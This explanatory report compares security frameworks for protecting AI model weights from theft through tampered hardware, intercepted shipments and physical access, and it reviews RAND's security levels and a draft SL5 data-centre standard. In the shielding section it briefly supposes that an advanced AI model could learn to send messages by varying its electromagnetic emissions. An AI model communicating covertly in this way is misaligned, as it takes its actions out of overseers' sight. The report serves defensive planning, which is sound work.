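The 2020 design paper lists what MITRE records about a technique, such as the operating systems it affects, the permissions it needs and the data that might reveal it. The list doesn't include the money or time the technique requires, or the attacker's chance of arrest. Hutchins and colleagues left the attacker's costs and benefits for further research.

The kill-chain paper argues that attackers reuse tools to save money and that defenders can force them to keep buying or building new ones. This worked against a group that sent three emails in a month, but an interception team might target a particular developer only once, leaving the developer with no earlier attempt to compare. A server manufacturer or freight company with many customers would have a better chance of seeing a pattern.

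The same omission affects network attacks, so it cannot by itself explain why physical attacks fit badly. But it matters more for physical attacks, because a failed burglary can put someone in prison, while a failed login attempt from abroad may have almost no consequences for the attacker.

Phase-based models can include such information. *Breaking the cyber kill chain by modelling* describes an earlier model that used colours to show how difficult each stage seemed. In another model, McQueen and colleagues divided an attack into five stages and looked for the weakest links by estimating how long a compromise would take. A developer could add the risk of arrest in a similar way, although reliable numbers would be hard to find.

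The usual defence of both models is that they were designed to help people detect and respond to attacks. An analyst who sees a strange login at night needs to know what the intruder might do next, and has little use for the price of the operation. A separate survey, *MITRE ATT&CK* (2023), supports this view. It describes ATT&CK as mainly a database of malicious activity and the kill chain as a general model for choosing responses. Strom and colleagues say that ATT&CK is not a checklist.

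That defence is only partly convincing, because both models are also meant to help set priorities. Strom and colleagues suggest that companies use ATT&CK to find gaps in their security and decide where to invest, and Hutchins and colleagues say that defenders can use the kill chain to prioritise spending on missing capabilities. A developer that relied only on these models could keep buying better network monitoring and never consider how its servers are shipped.

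### Why RAND made its own list

RAND drew on ATT&CK but did not organise its catalogue around it, because it wanted to concentrate on the theft of weights and spare readers outside the security industry extra terminology and structure. It did not criticise how ATT&CK handles physical attacks.

RAND calls its attack vectors a subset of a broader cyber kill chain, which covers all the actions attackers take in an offensive cyber operation. It says the vectors are "not limited to actions taken in the cyber domain", so they can include bribery and armed break-ins. RAND's scores also account for cost and risk, which makes them more useful for setting requirements.

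But the list doesn't put attacks in sequence. It includes both the altered server and the stolen drive, but doesn't show that the key from the server makes the drive worth stealing. RAND acknowledges that assessing vectors in isolation misses an attacker's ability to combine them creatively.

*Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) rejects the kill chain in favour of ATT&CK, arguing that real attackers often depart from the kill chain's idealised sequence and that its phases are hard to connect to specific defences. The altered server illustrates both problems. ATT&CK solves the first, but solves the second only for attacks that have a suitable entry.

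### Longer kill chains

Others have extended the kill chain to fill some of its gaps. *An Empirical Assessment of Endpoint Security Systems Against Advanced Persistent Threats* (2021) mentions an internal version for malicious insiders, such as disgruntled employees. This version is a better starting point for modeling the technician in the example, who can reach the drive without first breaking into the network.

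The Unified Kill Chain combines Lockheed Martin's phases with ATT&CK's tactics into 18 phases. Pols presented it in *Modeling Fancy Bear Cyber Attacks*, a master's thesis at Leiden University. Fancy Bear, also called Sednit, is the group to which ESET attributed the LoJax firmware implant. According to *Identification of Attack Paths Using Kill Chain and Attack Graphs* (Sadlek, Čeleda and Tovarňák, 2022), Pols was responding to criticism that Lockheed Martin's model focused on malware and gave too little support for analysing phishing.

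The longer chain describes the theft of the storage key much better because it has separate phases for stealing credentials, moving between machines and extracting data, all of which the original puts under actions on objectives. It also covers behaviour outside the organisation's perimeter. But none of its 18 phases covers gaining custody of equipment or getting it through an inspection, and the survey of ATT&CK research notes that the model still relies on a sequence.

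Hutchins and colleagues mention a chain that may be a better guide for hardware. Analysts of improvised bombs trace an attack from its funding to the explosion and look for ways to intervene at each stage. An equivalent for AI servers could start with the purchase order and continue through freight, acceptance, repair and disposal. The developer could use ATT&CK for anything an attacker does over the network during those stages.

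## What do CAPEC, NIST guidance and the System of Trust add?

ATT&CK has only one sub-technique for hardware that someone alters before delivery. Several other published models cover the subject in more detail. CAPEC, MITRE's catalogue of generic attack patterns, explains how attacks work. NIST's guidance covers risks and the controls that reduce them. MITRE's System of Trust lists reasons to trust or distrust suppliers, their products and their services.

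### CAPEC's attack patterns

An attack pattern describes a method of attack that could work against many products. A typical entry gives the access and skill the attacker needs, rough ratings of likelihood and severity, some defences and an example. The patterns have three levels of detail. A meta pattern describes a broad approach, a standard pattern describes a specific technique, and a detailed pattern usually applies a technique to a particular technology.

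MITRE also sorts the patterns into six domains by target, and three matter here. The Physical Security domain includes bypassing locks and surveillance, physical theft, and attacks on the integrity of hardware. The Hardware domain covers attacks on a device's components, such as disturbing a chip's power supply to make it malfunction. The Supply Chain domain includes modification during manufacture and manipulation during distribution. Some patterns appear in more than one domain.

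CAPEC's pattern for physical theft fills a gap in ATT&CK, which has no technique for physically stealing a drive from a server. In the pattern for bypassing physical security, MITRE warns that layered defences make it hard for a casual intruder to go unnoticed but work less well against a carefully planned break-in. An AI developer that has stopped ordinary burglars should therefore not assume that its defences would stop a state.

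According to CAPEC's pattern for modification during manufacture, studies have found that fewer than 10 transistors are enough to create a malicious function in a chip that contains billions. A buyer has almost no chance of finding such a change by looking at a circuit board.

CAPEC's coverage is uneven across a product's life. MITRE's *Supply Chain Risks* groups the relevant patterns by stage and lists 20 for development and production, many of them about software. It lists four for distribution and only one for acquisition and deployment, in which an attacker injects bad data while someone is configuring the system. CAPEC is therefore of little help when staff accept and connect a new server.

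### Three ways to swap a part

MITRE's CAPEC separates hardware tampering by where it happens. *Counterfeit Hardware Component Inserted During Product Assembly* (CAPEC-520) covers an attacker who inserts a malicious part during assembly. *Malicious Hardware Component Replacement* (CAPEC-522) covers a swap in the distribution channel and is the closest match for interdiction. *Hardware Component Substitution* (CAPEC-531) covers a swap on the system itself or at a site where an integrator keeps parts.

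| Pattern | Access the attacker needs | MITRE's example | Defences listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAPEC-520 | The assembly site, or the supply of parts to it | A firewall's network card that lets the attacker's traffic through | Buy from trusted vendors and find out where they get their parts |
| CAPEC-522 | The system, after it leaves the manufacturer and before the buyer deploys it | A processor card that lets the attacker communicate with the system remotely | Vetted couriers, anti-tamper devices, tamper-evident packaging, inspection |
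| CAPEC-531 | The system, or the integrator's site | A card reader that later lets the attacker into a building | None |

All three CAPEC entries correspond to the same ATT&CK sub-technique, Compromise Hardware Supply Chain. CAPEC's main advantage is that it lists them separately, because a trusted courier can help against CAPEC-522 but not against a corrupt assembly plant.

MITRE rates all three low in likelihood and high in severity, and says they require a high level of skill. But it gives one likelihood rating for all attackers, whereas RAND scores each class of attacker separately. A developer that read "low" in CAPEC might dismiss an attack that the states it most needs to worry about could realistically carry out.

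CAPEC-522 is the most useful of the three because it includes the attacker's preparation. The attacker has to choose a component, learn how the product travels and test the replacement on a separate unit before tampering with the real shipment. Each task gives the defender something to protect, such as the delivery route, which a developer can disclose to fewer people. An attacker may also find it harder to obtain a rack of AI servers for testing than an office computer, because the racks are expensive and have fewer buyers.

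CAPEC-531 is less clear about whether the attack happens before or after installation. Until 2015 its title ended with "After Installation", and the description still involves an attacker working directly on the system, but MITRE's example begins in a warehouse, with a card reader that has not yet been installed. The example is relevant to AI developers because it shows how an attacker could use the supply chain to get into a building. A company that inspects every server it buys might not inspect the card readers on the server room door.

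More seriously, MITRE presents a disputed story as fact in CAPEC-520. One of the entry's two examples is Bloomberg's story about malicious microchips on server motherboards, which the companies involved dispute. MITRE cites Bloomberg as its source and doesn't mention the denials. The entry's revision history suggests that MITRE added the example in February 2022, more than three years after the companies denied the story.

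MITRE's ATT&CK has no examples of compromised hardware supply chains, even though the NSA has described its own interceptions, so the attack looks less well documented than it is. MITRE's other catalogue, CAPEC, has the opposite problem because it presents Bloomberg's disputed story as fact. The entry, CAPEC-520, relies on Bloomberg's reporting and so isn't independent evidence for the story.

### Where the patterns came from

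CAPEC-520 and CAPEC-522 both cite *Supply Chain Attack Framework and Attack Patterns* (Miller, 2013), which MITRE produced for the US Department of Defense. It describes 41 attack patterns for inserting malicious hardware, software, firmware or information into a weapon or computer system before or after delivery. Each pattern has 12 attributes, including what the attacker does, how they do it, where they work and what they want.

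Reed, Miller and Popick, in *Supply Chain Attack Patterns*, a Defense Department version of the framework, set out eight possible points of attack. Six are places or organisations:

- the office running the purchase
- the main contractor
- subcontractors
- integrators
- software suppliers
- hardware suppliers.

The other two are the movement of goods and the movement of information between those places. Interdiction is an attack on the movement of goods, so it fits more clearly here than in ATT&CK. Classifying it this way draws attention to carriers and warehouses as well as factories.

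Miller's pattern A2 describes replacing legitimate hardware in the distribution channel in almost the same words as CAPEC-522. CAPEC-531 lists no source, but like Miller's report, it refers to replacing a "tested and approved" component. All three CAPEC patterns entered the catalogue in version 2.6, which MITRE's *News & Events* (2014) announced in July 2014, seven months after the date on Miller's report.

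Miller took A2 from a NIST guide to risk assessment and an earlier MITRE catalogue. A pattern about malware on a replacement server motherboard comes from a 2010 post on the technology news site Slashdot about infected motherboards that Dell had shipped. Many other patterns draw partly on interviews with people who manage supply-chain risk. These sources let Miller include attacks that ATT&CK might leave out for lack of public reports, but a pattern's presence in Miller's catalogue is therefore weak evidence that anyone has carried it out.

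The catalogues also borrowed from each other. CAPEC already had a supply-chain category in version 1.6, according to MITRE's *News & Events* (2010). Miller used CAPEC as a source, and CAPEC later drew on Miller. So when NIST, Miller and CAPEC all describe the same attack, the descriptions may come from one judgement rather than three independent ones.

Miller's purpose also affects how well the patterns suit AI developers. Patterns A2, A11, A12 and A15 all involve tampering with hardware or firmware in transit. Miller lists disruption and corruption among the attacker's goals for all four, and destruction for two, but does not list disclosure of information for any of them. This makes sense for a weapons programme worried that a system will fail in battle. But the NSA intercepted equipment to gather information, and someone stealing model weights would have the same goal.

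Miller's catalogue explicitly excludes physical attacks on systems already in operation and "malicious extraction", which includes the loss of intellectual property. A company using it to plan defences against weight theft would have to add both.

The report also lists 20 countermeasures but doesn't elaborate on them. Some are familiar, such as trusted shipping and visual inspection. Others get less attention elsewhere, such as hiding the buyer's identity, keeping a large stock of spare parts and hiring a team to test the supply chain by attacking it. Spare parts could help an AI developer by reducing the number of urgent deliveries that an interceptor could target.

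### How current CAPEC is

MITRE released CAPEC version 3.9, with 559 patterns, on 24 January 2023, and it was still the current version in September 2026 (MITRE, *CAPEC List Version 3.9*). The latest item in MITRE's *News & Events* (2023) is a March thank-you to users for completing a survey.

General attack patterns age more slowly than lists of software flaws, and the basics of replacing a part during shipping have not changed since 2023. But CAPEC's links to ATT&CK date from version 12, and MITRE released version 20 in October 2026. CAPEC also predates the three memory-bus attacks of 2025, so it can't reflect how cheap the equipment for such attacks has become.

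One of the older gaps concerns goods in transit. In *Supply Chain Attacks*, Robert Martin, who had led CAPEC in its early days, told its users in 2022 that the catalogue didn't directly cover the movement of goods through loading docks, storage sites and rail yards, and he suggested expanding it. This slightly overstated the gap, since CAPEC-522 already covered malicious hardware replacement during distribution, but CAPEC has no detailed account of the route itself.

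At the same event, Joe Jarzombek of the chip-design software company Synopsys asked for signs that would show a product had already been compromised. Martin replied that about a dozen years earlier, people had started work on recording such signs, for example a broken seal. CAPEC-522 still offers only general advice to inspect components for evidence of tampering.

### NIST's risk scenarios

NIST's main guide to this subject is *Cybersecurity Supply Chain Risk Management Practices for Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-161 Revision 1, 2022). It covers decisions at the level of the whole organisation, a particular business activity, and an individual system. It is broader than an attack catalogue because it also covers who in a company is responsible for a risk and who can pay to reduce it.

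The guide describes risks through threat scenarios, each of which covers who or what might cause harm, the weakness involved and the likely result. The organisation then estimates likelihood and impact, decides how much risk it can accept, and compares the cost of possible controls with the risk that would remain.

NIST provides six example scenarios:

1. A foreign government influences or controls a supplier.
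2. Counterfeit telecoms parts enter a system.
3. A supplier's partnership exposes it to industrial espionage.
4. Someone inserts malicious code.
5. Someone compromises a system by accident.
6. A system contains reused components with known weaknesses.

None of these scenarios is about an intercepted shipment. The espionage scenario is the closest to weight theft because the attacker wants information. It involves a chip company considering using another firm's factory. A developer could use the same template to write a scenario in which a foreign intelligence service alters a server in a warehouse.

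The numbers are hard to choose. Suppose a developer values a model at $5 billion and estimates a 2% chance each year that someone will steal it through an intercepted server. The expected loss is $100 million a year, so a measure that halves the risk for $10 million a year is clearly worthwhile, because it prevents an expected loss of $50 million. If the true chance is 0.02%, the same measure prevents an expected loss of only $500,000 a year, far less than it costs.

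As Martin pointed out, there are no statistics to base supply-chain attack probabilities on, so nobody can say which estimate is more accurate. NIST's method is still useful for exposing assumptions, but the final figure may look more precise than it is.

### NIST's catalogue of controls

*Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53 Revision 5, 2020) is NIST's general list of security controls. It groups them into 20 families, including supply-chain risk (SR) and physical and environmental protection (PE). A companion document, SP 800-53B, selects controls for low, moderate and high baselines according to how much harm a security failure could do.

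| Point of concern | Control | What the organisation does | Lowest baseline that includes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying | SR-5, acquisition strategies | Chooses buying methods that reduce risk, such as concealing what equipment is for | Low |
| Secrecy of orders | SR-7, supply chain operations security | Protects information about suppliers and purchases | None |
| History of parts | SR-4, provenance | Records where components came from and how they changed | None |
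| Tampering | SR-9, tamper resistance and detection | Runs a programme to protect systems from tampering | High |
| Arrival | SR-10, inspection | Inspects chosen components at random, at set intervals or when there is cause for concern | Low |
| Repair | SR-11(2), control over service and repair | Keeps track of parts awaiting repair or return to service | Low |
| Equipment leaving the site | PE-16, delivery and removal | Authorises and records what enters and leaves | Low |
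| Stray signals | PE-19, information leakage | Protects against leaks through electromagnetic signals | None |
| Disposal | SR-12, component disposal | Disposes of components and data by approved methods | Low |

These controls cover several of the steps that ATT&CK leaves out. For instance, PE-16 could expose a technician who leaves with a drive, and SR-12 deals with failed drives. But even the high baseline doesn't require an organisation to track provenance or keep its purchases secret, so a developer that wants to use decoy addresses like Cisco's would have to choose to do so.

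SP 800-53 also leaves many details open. An organisation using SR-10 has to choose which components to inspect and how often, and the control gives no method for recognising an unwanted chip on an accelerator board. A company could satisfy an auditor with a quick look at the packaging, so compliance alone is weak evidence of protection against a state. This flexibility does let a hospital and a military network use the same catalogue, and it allowed Thiergart and colleagues to draw on NIST's controls for their draft SL5 standard.

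### Comparing a device with its factory record

NIST gives more practical help in *Validating the Integrity of Computing Devices* (SP 1800-34, 2022). For this guide, it built a demonstration with companies including Dell, HP, HPE, Intel and Seagate.

The manufacturer records which components are in a computer and signs the record. The signed record is linked to the computer's Trusted Platform Module, the security chip mentioned in ATT&CK's advice on start-up checks. When the computer arrives, the buyer uses software to list its components and compares the list with the manufacturer's record. The buyer can repeat the comparison while the computer is in use, which may reveal a part that someone swapped during a repair.

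This provides the reliable starting record that ATT&CK's detection strategy for altered hardware lacks. It may catch an interceptor who replaces a network card with a different one, but it can miss a component that doesn't identify itself to the computer, such as an interposer that only monitors electrical signals.

NIST excludes manufacturing processes that the customer can't verify, so if a dishonest factory adds an implant and then signs a record of the altered machine, comparing the machine with that record won't reveal the implant. The demonstration also used ordinary laptops and servers, so a developer would need to ask whether the maker of an AI rack can provide equally detailed records for its accelerators, switches and cooling controllers.

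### Reasons to trust a supplier

The System of Trust focuses on the companies that supply the equipment. According to a MITRE press release (2022), it includes a knowledge base of supply-chain risks and a process for assessing them. Version 1.4.1, the current edition of MITRE's *System of Trust Body of Knowledge* (2025), contains 701 risk factors and 1,363 risk measures in a hierarchy of 243 categories. A risk measure is a yes-or-no question that helps show whether a risk factor is present.

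The System of Trust hierarchy begins with suppliers, supplies (products) and services. These contain 15 main categories: seven for suppliers, four for supplies and four for services. Some older MITRE pages mention only 14, probably because they predate a category about the availability of supplies.

For example, supplier risks include financial stability, which includes short-term financial health. One risk factor there is that the supplier isn't profitable enough, and one measure of that is whether its operating margin is below zero. This is relevant to hardware tampering because a supplier in financial trouble could be easier for an intelligence agency to buy or bribe.

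Other questions are more obviously relevant, such as whether more than half of a supplier's contractual obligations are in countries of concern. An entire category covers links to foreign intelligence services or militaries.

In MITRE's *SoT Body of Knowledge*, the category closest to interdiction is "supply malicious taint", which covers deliberate harm to a product's integrity. It has nine subcategories, including manufacturing, transport, facilities, packaging and maintenance. Another category, relevant to developers that rent their servers, covers physical access to the equipment behind a service. ATT&CK has no comparable categories because it describes an attacker's actions, not the circumstances that make a supplier vulnerable.

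MITRE's *System of Trust Framework* explains that an organisation begins with a ready-made profile or a few questions that narrow the list, rather than asking all 1,363 questions about every purchase. Some answers come from public records such as company filings and sanctions lists. Others come from the supplier, independent certificates or, for governments, intelligence agencies. A small AI developer may therefore be unable to answer the questions that matter most, such as whether a foreign intelligence service secretly controls a supplier.

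### Turning answers into a score

The answers feed into a weighted score, and each organisation can adjust the weights. MITRE's *Scoring Risk* gives the example of foreign ownership, which might rule out a supplier for a government agency but matter less to a private company.

MITRE also recognises that a simple average can hide a serious problem. If an assessment covered 100 equally weighted risk factors and the only one present was that a foreign intelligence service controls the supplier, the average risk score would be just 1%. MITRE says its scoring has to prevent this and allow for missing information, but its description of the method doesn't include a formula. A developer would be safer treating a few findings as grounds for rejection, whatever the total score.

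Descriptions of the score conflict. Martin said the project was moving away from multiplying probability by impact and towards evidence that a risk is present or under control, but MITRE also describes the result as a "probabilistic risk assessment". A weighted set of yes-or-no answers doesn't give a probability unless someone has checked it against real outcomes, and Martin's point about missing statistics suggests that nobody can. A score of 20% should not be read as a one-in-five chance of tampering or compared directly with RAND's estimates.

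A good score also gives limited protection against interdiction. The NSA intercepted Cisco's equipment without any known help from Cisco, so a careful customer could have scored the manufacturer highly and still received an altered router. The questions about transport and packaging may help, but an intelligence agency can intercept a shipment on whichever part of the route the supplier knows least about.

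### Models for spacecraft and embedded devices

Spacecraft engineers have strong reason to worry about altered hardware, because they can rarely open a satellite after launch. Two catalogues adapt ATT&CK's format to spacecraft. The Aerospace Corporation, an American non-profit research organisation, publishes SPARTA, and the European Space Agency publishes SPACE-SHIELD.

Aerospace Corporation's *Compromise Supply Chain* (2022) lists eight countermeasures for compromised hardware supply chains, while ATT&CK's corresponding entry lists only one. The eight include identifying the most critical components, reviewing suppliers, buying from the original manufacturer, using trusted chip foundries and physically inspecting equipment.

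SPARTA also links each countermeasure to controls in SP 800-53. A satellite engineer can start with an attack and find the relevant requirements, and an AI developer could use most of the same links. The advice on foundries is less practical for AI developers, who normally buy finished accelerators and can't choose who manufactures the chips.

SPACE-SHIELD has an entry for nearly the same attack, including cases where someone persuades a manufacturer to use non-genuine parts. The entry lists no countermeasures and states that preventive controls cannot easily mitigate the attack. But ATT&CK uses the same standard wording for techniques with no listed mitigation, so the wording is weak evidence that prevention is impossible, and SPARTA's list of countermeasures is a better guide.

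MITRE's EMB3D, first published in full in 2024, covers embedded devices, such as the computers inside industrial equipment. For each device property, such as having external memory or a debugging port, it lists the threats that apply and suggests mitigations. The threats include intercepting data on an internal link, reading memory chips directly and learning secrets from power use or electromagnetic signals.

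EMB3D is the best match among these models for attacks on a running server, even though it is not about AI servers. The memory-bus attacks on Intel and AMD processors are examples of intercepting an internal link, and a BMC is a small embedded computer. EMB3D also accepts laboratory demonstrations as evidence, and distinguishes them from attacks that real adversaries have carried out, so it can cover physical attacks before anyone has been caught using them.

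Most of EMB3D's mitigations are for manufacturers, because a customer can't add encryption to a finished memory controller. A developer could still use the list of mitigations to question suppliers before buying. EMB3D is separate from MITRE's Embedded Systems Threat Matrix, whose launch SecurityWeek reported in January 2026.

### One purchase of AI servers

Suppose an AI developer orders 200 servers from an integrator. The servers travel by air, spend a week in a warehouse and then go to a rented data centre. During that week, a foreign intelligence service opens one server and adds an implant that can steal encryption keys.

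Before placing the order, the developer could use the System of Trust to compare integrators and ask about their carriers and warehouses. It might reject any that won't say where they store equipment. It could also write a warehouse tampering scenario in NIST's format and use it to justify paying for better transport. None of this would reveal the implant, but it could make the attack harder.

CAPEC-522 is most useful while the developer is planning delivery. The developer's staff could go through the attacker's preparations and decide what to hide, which couriers to use and what seals to require. They could also follow Miller's suggestion and hire specialists to attempt a harmless alteration during an ordinary delivery. If the receiving staff missed it, the developer would learn more about its own defences than it could from any general likelihood rating.

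When the servers arrive, the developer can use NIST's practice guide to compare each one with its factory record. If the implant has changed a listed component, the comparison may reveal the change. Otherwise, the developer depends on the physical inspections it has chosen under SR-10. The System of Trust gives no reason to single out the server with the implant, because all 200 came from the same reputable integrator.

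Once the servers are running, the developer can use EMB3D to work out which internal links someone could tap. Controls on repairs and on equipment leaving the site become more important, because a stolen key is more useful to an attacker who can also steal the drive it decrypts. SR-12 is a reminder to control where the parts go when the servers are retired.

The models work best together, but their coverage of attackers, cost and detection differs:

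| Model | Stages it covers best | Information about the attacker | Information about cost | Help with detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAPEC | Manufacture and distribution | Access and skill needed | Skill, but no price | General advice to inspect |
| Miller's framework | Design to maintenance, before or between periods of use | Job, position and goal | None | Names methods without explaining them |
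| SP 800-161 | The whole supply chain | Chosen by the user for each scenario | Cost of the defence | Depends on the controls chosen |
| SP 800-53 | Purchase to disposal | None for individual controls | None | Requires inspection and monitoring, but leaves the method open |
| SP 1800-34 | Delivery and use | None | None | Comparison with a signed factory record |
| System of Trust | Choosing and reviewing suppliers | Ownership, foreign links and motives | None for the attack | Signs of a risky supplier, with some questions about products |
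| SPARTA's hardware entry | Before delivery | None | None | Physical inspection and testing |
| SPACE-SHIELD's hardware entry | Before delivery | None | None | None |
| EMB3D | Design and use of the device | Evidence of use by real attackers | None | Little, as it concentrates on prevention |

None of them estimates what the attack would cost the intelligence service. RAND's budgets for its five attacker classes are more useful for that, although they apply to whole operations rather than a single altered server.

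### What they leave out about model weights

None of these sources gives specific advice on protecting model weights. Several recommend identifying critical components, but a developer has to work out which ones are critical. The developer might start with accelerators because they hold the weights, and overlook a small management controller that can help an attacker obtain the key.

These catalogues also don't account for the unusual size of model weights. An implant too slow to send out the weights can still send out the key that decrypts them, so the developer has to assess combinations of attacks that the catalogues mostly describe separately.

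Recovery also differs, because replacing a sabotaged server can restore the service but can't get back a stolen copy of a model, which the thief can keep running. After finding an implant, a developer would have to work out which keys and weights the server could reach, change the keys, and consider whether the weights had already been copied.

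## What do AI security levels require against these routes?

RAND used its list of attack vectors to decide what a developer should do at each of its five security levels, SL1 to SL5. It usually introduced a measure at the lowest level whose attackers score above 1 for the attack that the measure guards against. For example, side-channel attacks first score above 1 for OC4, so protection against stray emissions first appears at SL4. Each level also includes the requirements of the levels below it.

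RAND adjusted the levels after consulting experts, partly to account for how measures interact and the need for a second defence if one fails, so some measures come earlier or later than the scores imply. For example, guards appear at SL1, although RAND rated direct physical access as infeasible for the two weakest classes of attacker. Planted USB devices are feasible even for amateurs, but training staff not to plug them in starts only at SL2.

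### RAND's measures, level by level

| Level | The site and its visitors | Devices and equipment | Suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Weights mainly in cloud companies' guarded data centres | Recent devices with a root of trust | Check on the reputation of important software |
| SL2 | Guards, entry for authorised people only, a log of visitors | Weights on servers only, never on laptops | Security review of every new supplier |
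| SL3 | Two locked doors or staffed checkpoints on every route to the servers, frequent sweeps for intruders (e.g. hourly) | Routine sweeps for unauthorised devices (e.g. monthly), separate machines for weights | Hardware from reviewed companies with no allegations of espionage |
| SL4 | Guards and electronic systems that stop one or two people from getting in without further approval | No phones, laptops or USB sticks nearby, audited source code for all hardware | No third-party access to the weights |
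| SL5 | Several armed guards, nobody alone with the system | Frequent inspections (e.g. weekly) for drill holes, bugs and replaced cables | Hardware made in-house or recommended by a highly reliable source, such as the national security community |

Sweeps are a weak defence on their own. A hidden device with a mobile modem sending 20 megabits per second could send out more than six terabytes in the month between two sweeps. But at SL3 RAND also requires staff to use the weights only through interfaces that make copying difficult, and the developer to have two independent layers of security, each of which should hold even if the other fails completely. RAND requires four layers at SL4 and eight at SL5.

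A developer that rents its servers would find SL4 difficult to achieve. RAND calls for the machines that hold weights to be in a room without untrusted equipment, out of sight of windows and away from thin shared walls. It doubts that a standard cloud service could meet the SL4 requirements, though a more specialised one might.

A developer could build the rooms and hire the guards for SL4 today, but some of the hardware is also not yet available. RAND calls for confidential computing that resists physical attacks, "when available", and noted in 2024 that GPUs did not offer it. The chip vendors' threat models still exclude such attacks. RAND also described network cards and GPUs as a particularly large gap in hardware auditing.

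At SL5, weights that are not serving users stay on a network with no outside connection, and no more than 50 gigabytes of data may leave it each month by any means. At that rate, a one-terabyte model could leave in 20 months. RAND warns that a thief may settle for a compressed copy with 4 bits per parameter. If the original uses one byte per parameter, that copy could leave in 10 months. The cap alone would therefore not stop a patient insider. SL5 also requires several people to review and approve every transfer, which is a stronger safeguard.

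For models that do serve users, RAND proposed a new kind of hardware security module, a tamper-resistant box that organisations use to hold encryption keys. The new version, which did not yet exist, would hold the model itself and could run or fine-tune it, but could never output the weights. RAND asked for an enclosure that meets level 6 of FIPS 140-3, an American standard for cryptographic equipment. That standard has only four levels, so RAND probably meant the strongest protection available. In 2024 RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve at the time and expected developers to need help from the national security community.

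None of RAND's five levels mentions couriers, sealed packaging or delivery routes. The supplier rules cover whom to buy from, so a developer could follow them at SL5 and still receive a server that someone had altered in transit. From SL4 up, RAND requires an automatic check on devices before they join the network, which may catch altered firmware. The SL5 inspections might find an added component, but only after the server is in the isolated network.

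### A data centre built like a classified room

The most detailed plan for SL5 is the draft standard that Thiergart and colleagues published in March 2026. They wrote it for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project that includes security staff from AI developers, data centre companies and government. The draft adds requirements to the controls in NIST's SP 800-53 and focuses on measures that take years to prepare.

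The draft divides a developer's systems into two parts. "Weight Enclaves" contain the protected models and every machine that needs direct access to their weights. The surrounding "SL5 Network" contains other research systems and has no connection to outside networks. All of this equipment must be inside "Red Zones", which follow selected parts of ICD 705, the American rules for rooms where agencies handle their most sensitive intelligence.

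A Red Zone is fully enclosed by walls, floor and ceiling, with no gaps around pipes or cables. It has soundproofing and radio shielding, and its power is filtered because an eavesdropper can learn about what a computer is doing from its power line. It has no windows unless safety codes require them. All equipment is wired, and wireless devices, cameras and microphones are forbidden. Sensors cover every entrance, and motion detectors cover the space inside. Guards must respond to an alarm within 5 minutes if protected material is in the open, or within 15 minutes if it is locked in approved containers.

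Every entrance has a vestibule with two interlocking doors, so that nobody can slip in behind someone authorised. Only staff with the highest of five internal clearances may enter without an escort, and two of them must always be present. Everyone else, including a manufacturer's engineers, must be escorted continuously by someone with that clearance, and staff log everything the visitor does. These rules would make it much harder for a bribed technician to add an interposer or remove a drive. They would also take up a lot of cleared staff's time, because hardware in the building fails every day and every repair by an outside engineer would need an escort.

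Inside the Weight Enclaves, the racks that process protected models have their own shielding. The draft's benchmark is a reduction of 100 decibels, which cuts a signal's power by a factor of ten billion. Thiergart and colleagues include this shielding because foreign states can extract information from stray emissions, and because an advanced AI model might learn to send messages by varying them. They are still unsure whether racks need the full reduction.

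The hardware cap on data leaving a Weight Enclave works even if nobody notices the theft, but only if the model is much larger than the outputs that staff legitimately need. Thiergart and colleagues have not set a figure, because the right limit depends on the size of the model and how long the developer wants a theft to take. Enclave traffic that leaves a Red Zone must travel through hardened, alarmed conduits even if it is encrypted, whereas the ordinary rules for classified rooms require this only for unencrypted traffic.

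The developer's own chief security officer or site security manager certifies that the building meets these rules. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that self-certification may give less assurance than government accreditation. A manager under pressure to open a data centre on time has a reason to be lenient, so an outside inspection would be worthwhile even if no law requires one.

### Accelerators that resist tampering

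The draft requires accelerators to protect weights even if an attacker has taken over the rest of the server, is recording traffic between chips, or is attacking the chip itself. Each accelerator must have an identity key from the factory and run only signed firmware and code. The chip, not the host server, must control who can read its memory. Tamper protection must cover the root of trust as well as the computing cores and memory, which hold unencrypted weights during computation. A chip that detects tampering might erase its sensitive data.

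Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that commercial accelerators do not meet these requirements. They point to Blackwell's reliance on the main processor, and add that current products have no defence against an attacker who combines several individually approved operations to leak data.

The draft suggests two answers to this last problem. One is Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design that does not require trusting the main processor and checks that tasks run in an approved order. The other is to let accelerators run only large, pre-combined operations that the developer has already verified. This needs no help from chip makers but takes more engineering by the developer. Neither replaces a chip that resists physical tampering, and Thiergart and colleagues list the availability of suitable accelerators as an open question.

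### Rules for suppliers

The draft's supply-chain section contains nine controls. For most of them, Thiergart and colleagues tell developers to follow NIST's supply-chain guide, SP 800-161, but they wrote new requirements for accelerators.

| Control | What it requires |
|---|---|
| SR-3(1), diverse supply base | More than one source for critical components where possible |
| SR-3(3), sub-tier flow down | The same security terms for subcontractors, with checks on suppliers several steps removed |
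| SR-5(2), assessment before acceptance | Tests on a sample of accelerators to confirm that their security features work |
| SR-6, supplier reviews | Continuous assessment of all suppliers against the same criteria |
| SR-9, tamper protection | Protection wherever an accelerator holds unencrypted data |
| SR-9(1), protection throughout the life cycle | Anti-tamper measures by the chip maker during design, manufacture and integration |
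| SR-10, inspection | X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests before first use and periodically afterwards |
| SR-11, authenticity | Lists of approved bidders and manufacturers, to keep out counterfeits |
| SR-13, supplier inventory | A record of every supplier, what it provides and how critical it is |

SR-10 is the most relevant to interdiction because it could reveal a change made after the server left the factory. The tests under SR-5(2) show whether a type of accelerator blocks host access to its memory and rejects unsigned firmware, so they would probably miss a single altered unit elsewhere in the shipment.

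Two of the controls depend on suppliers that a developer may not be able to use. Few companies make leading accelerators, so a second source may not exist, in which case the draft allows other precautions. The American government's Trusted Foundry programme could supply some components from vetted factories, but private companies can use it only if they are working on a government contract.

### Why begin with measures that take years?

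The SL5 Task Force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to do so. Six months is enough time to hire guards or ban phones, but not to rebuild a data centre as a shielded enclosure or redesign a chip. Thiergart and colleagues point out that chip makers have to include security features before they finalise a design for manufacture, so developers must state their requirements while the chip is still being designed.

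The date reflects what AI may soon be able to do. The main case is a developer that is close to fully automating AI research, when a model may be worth more for internal research than for serving customers. A state would then have a stronger reason to steal it, and the developer would lose less by cutting it off from the internet.

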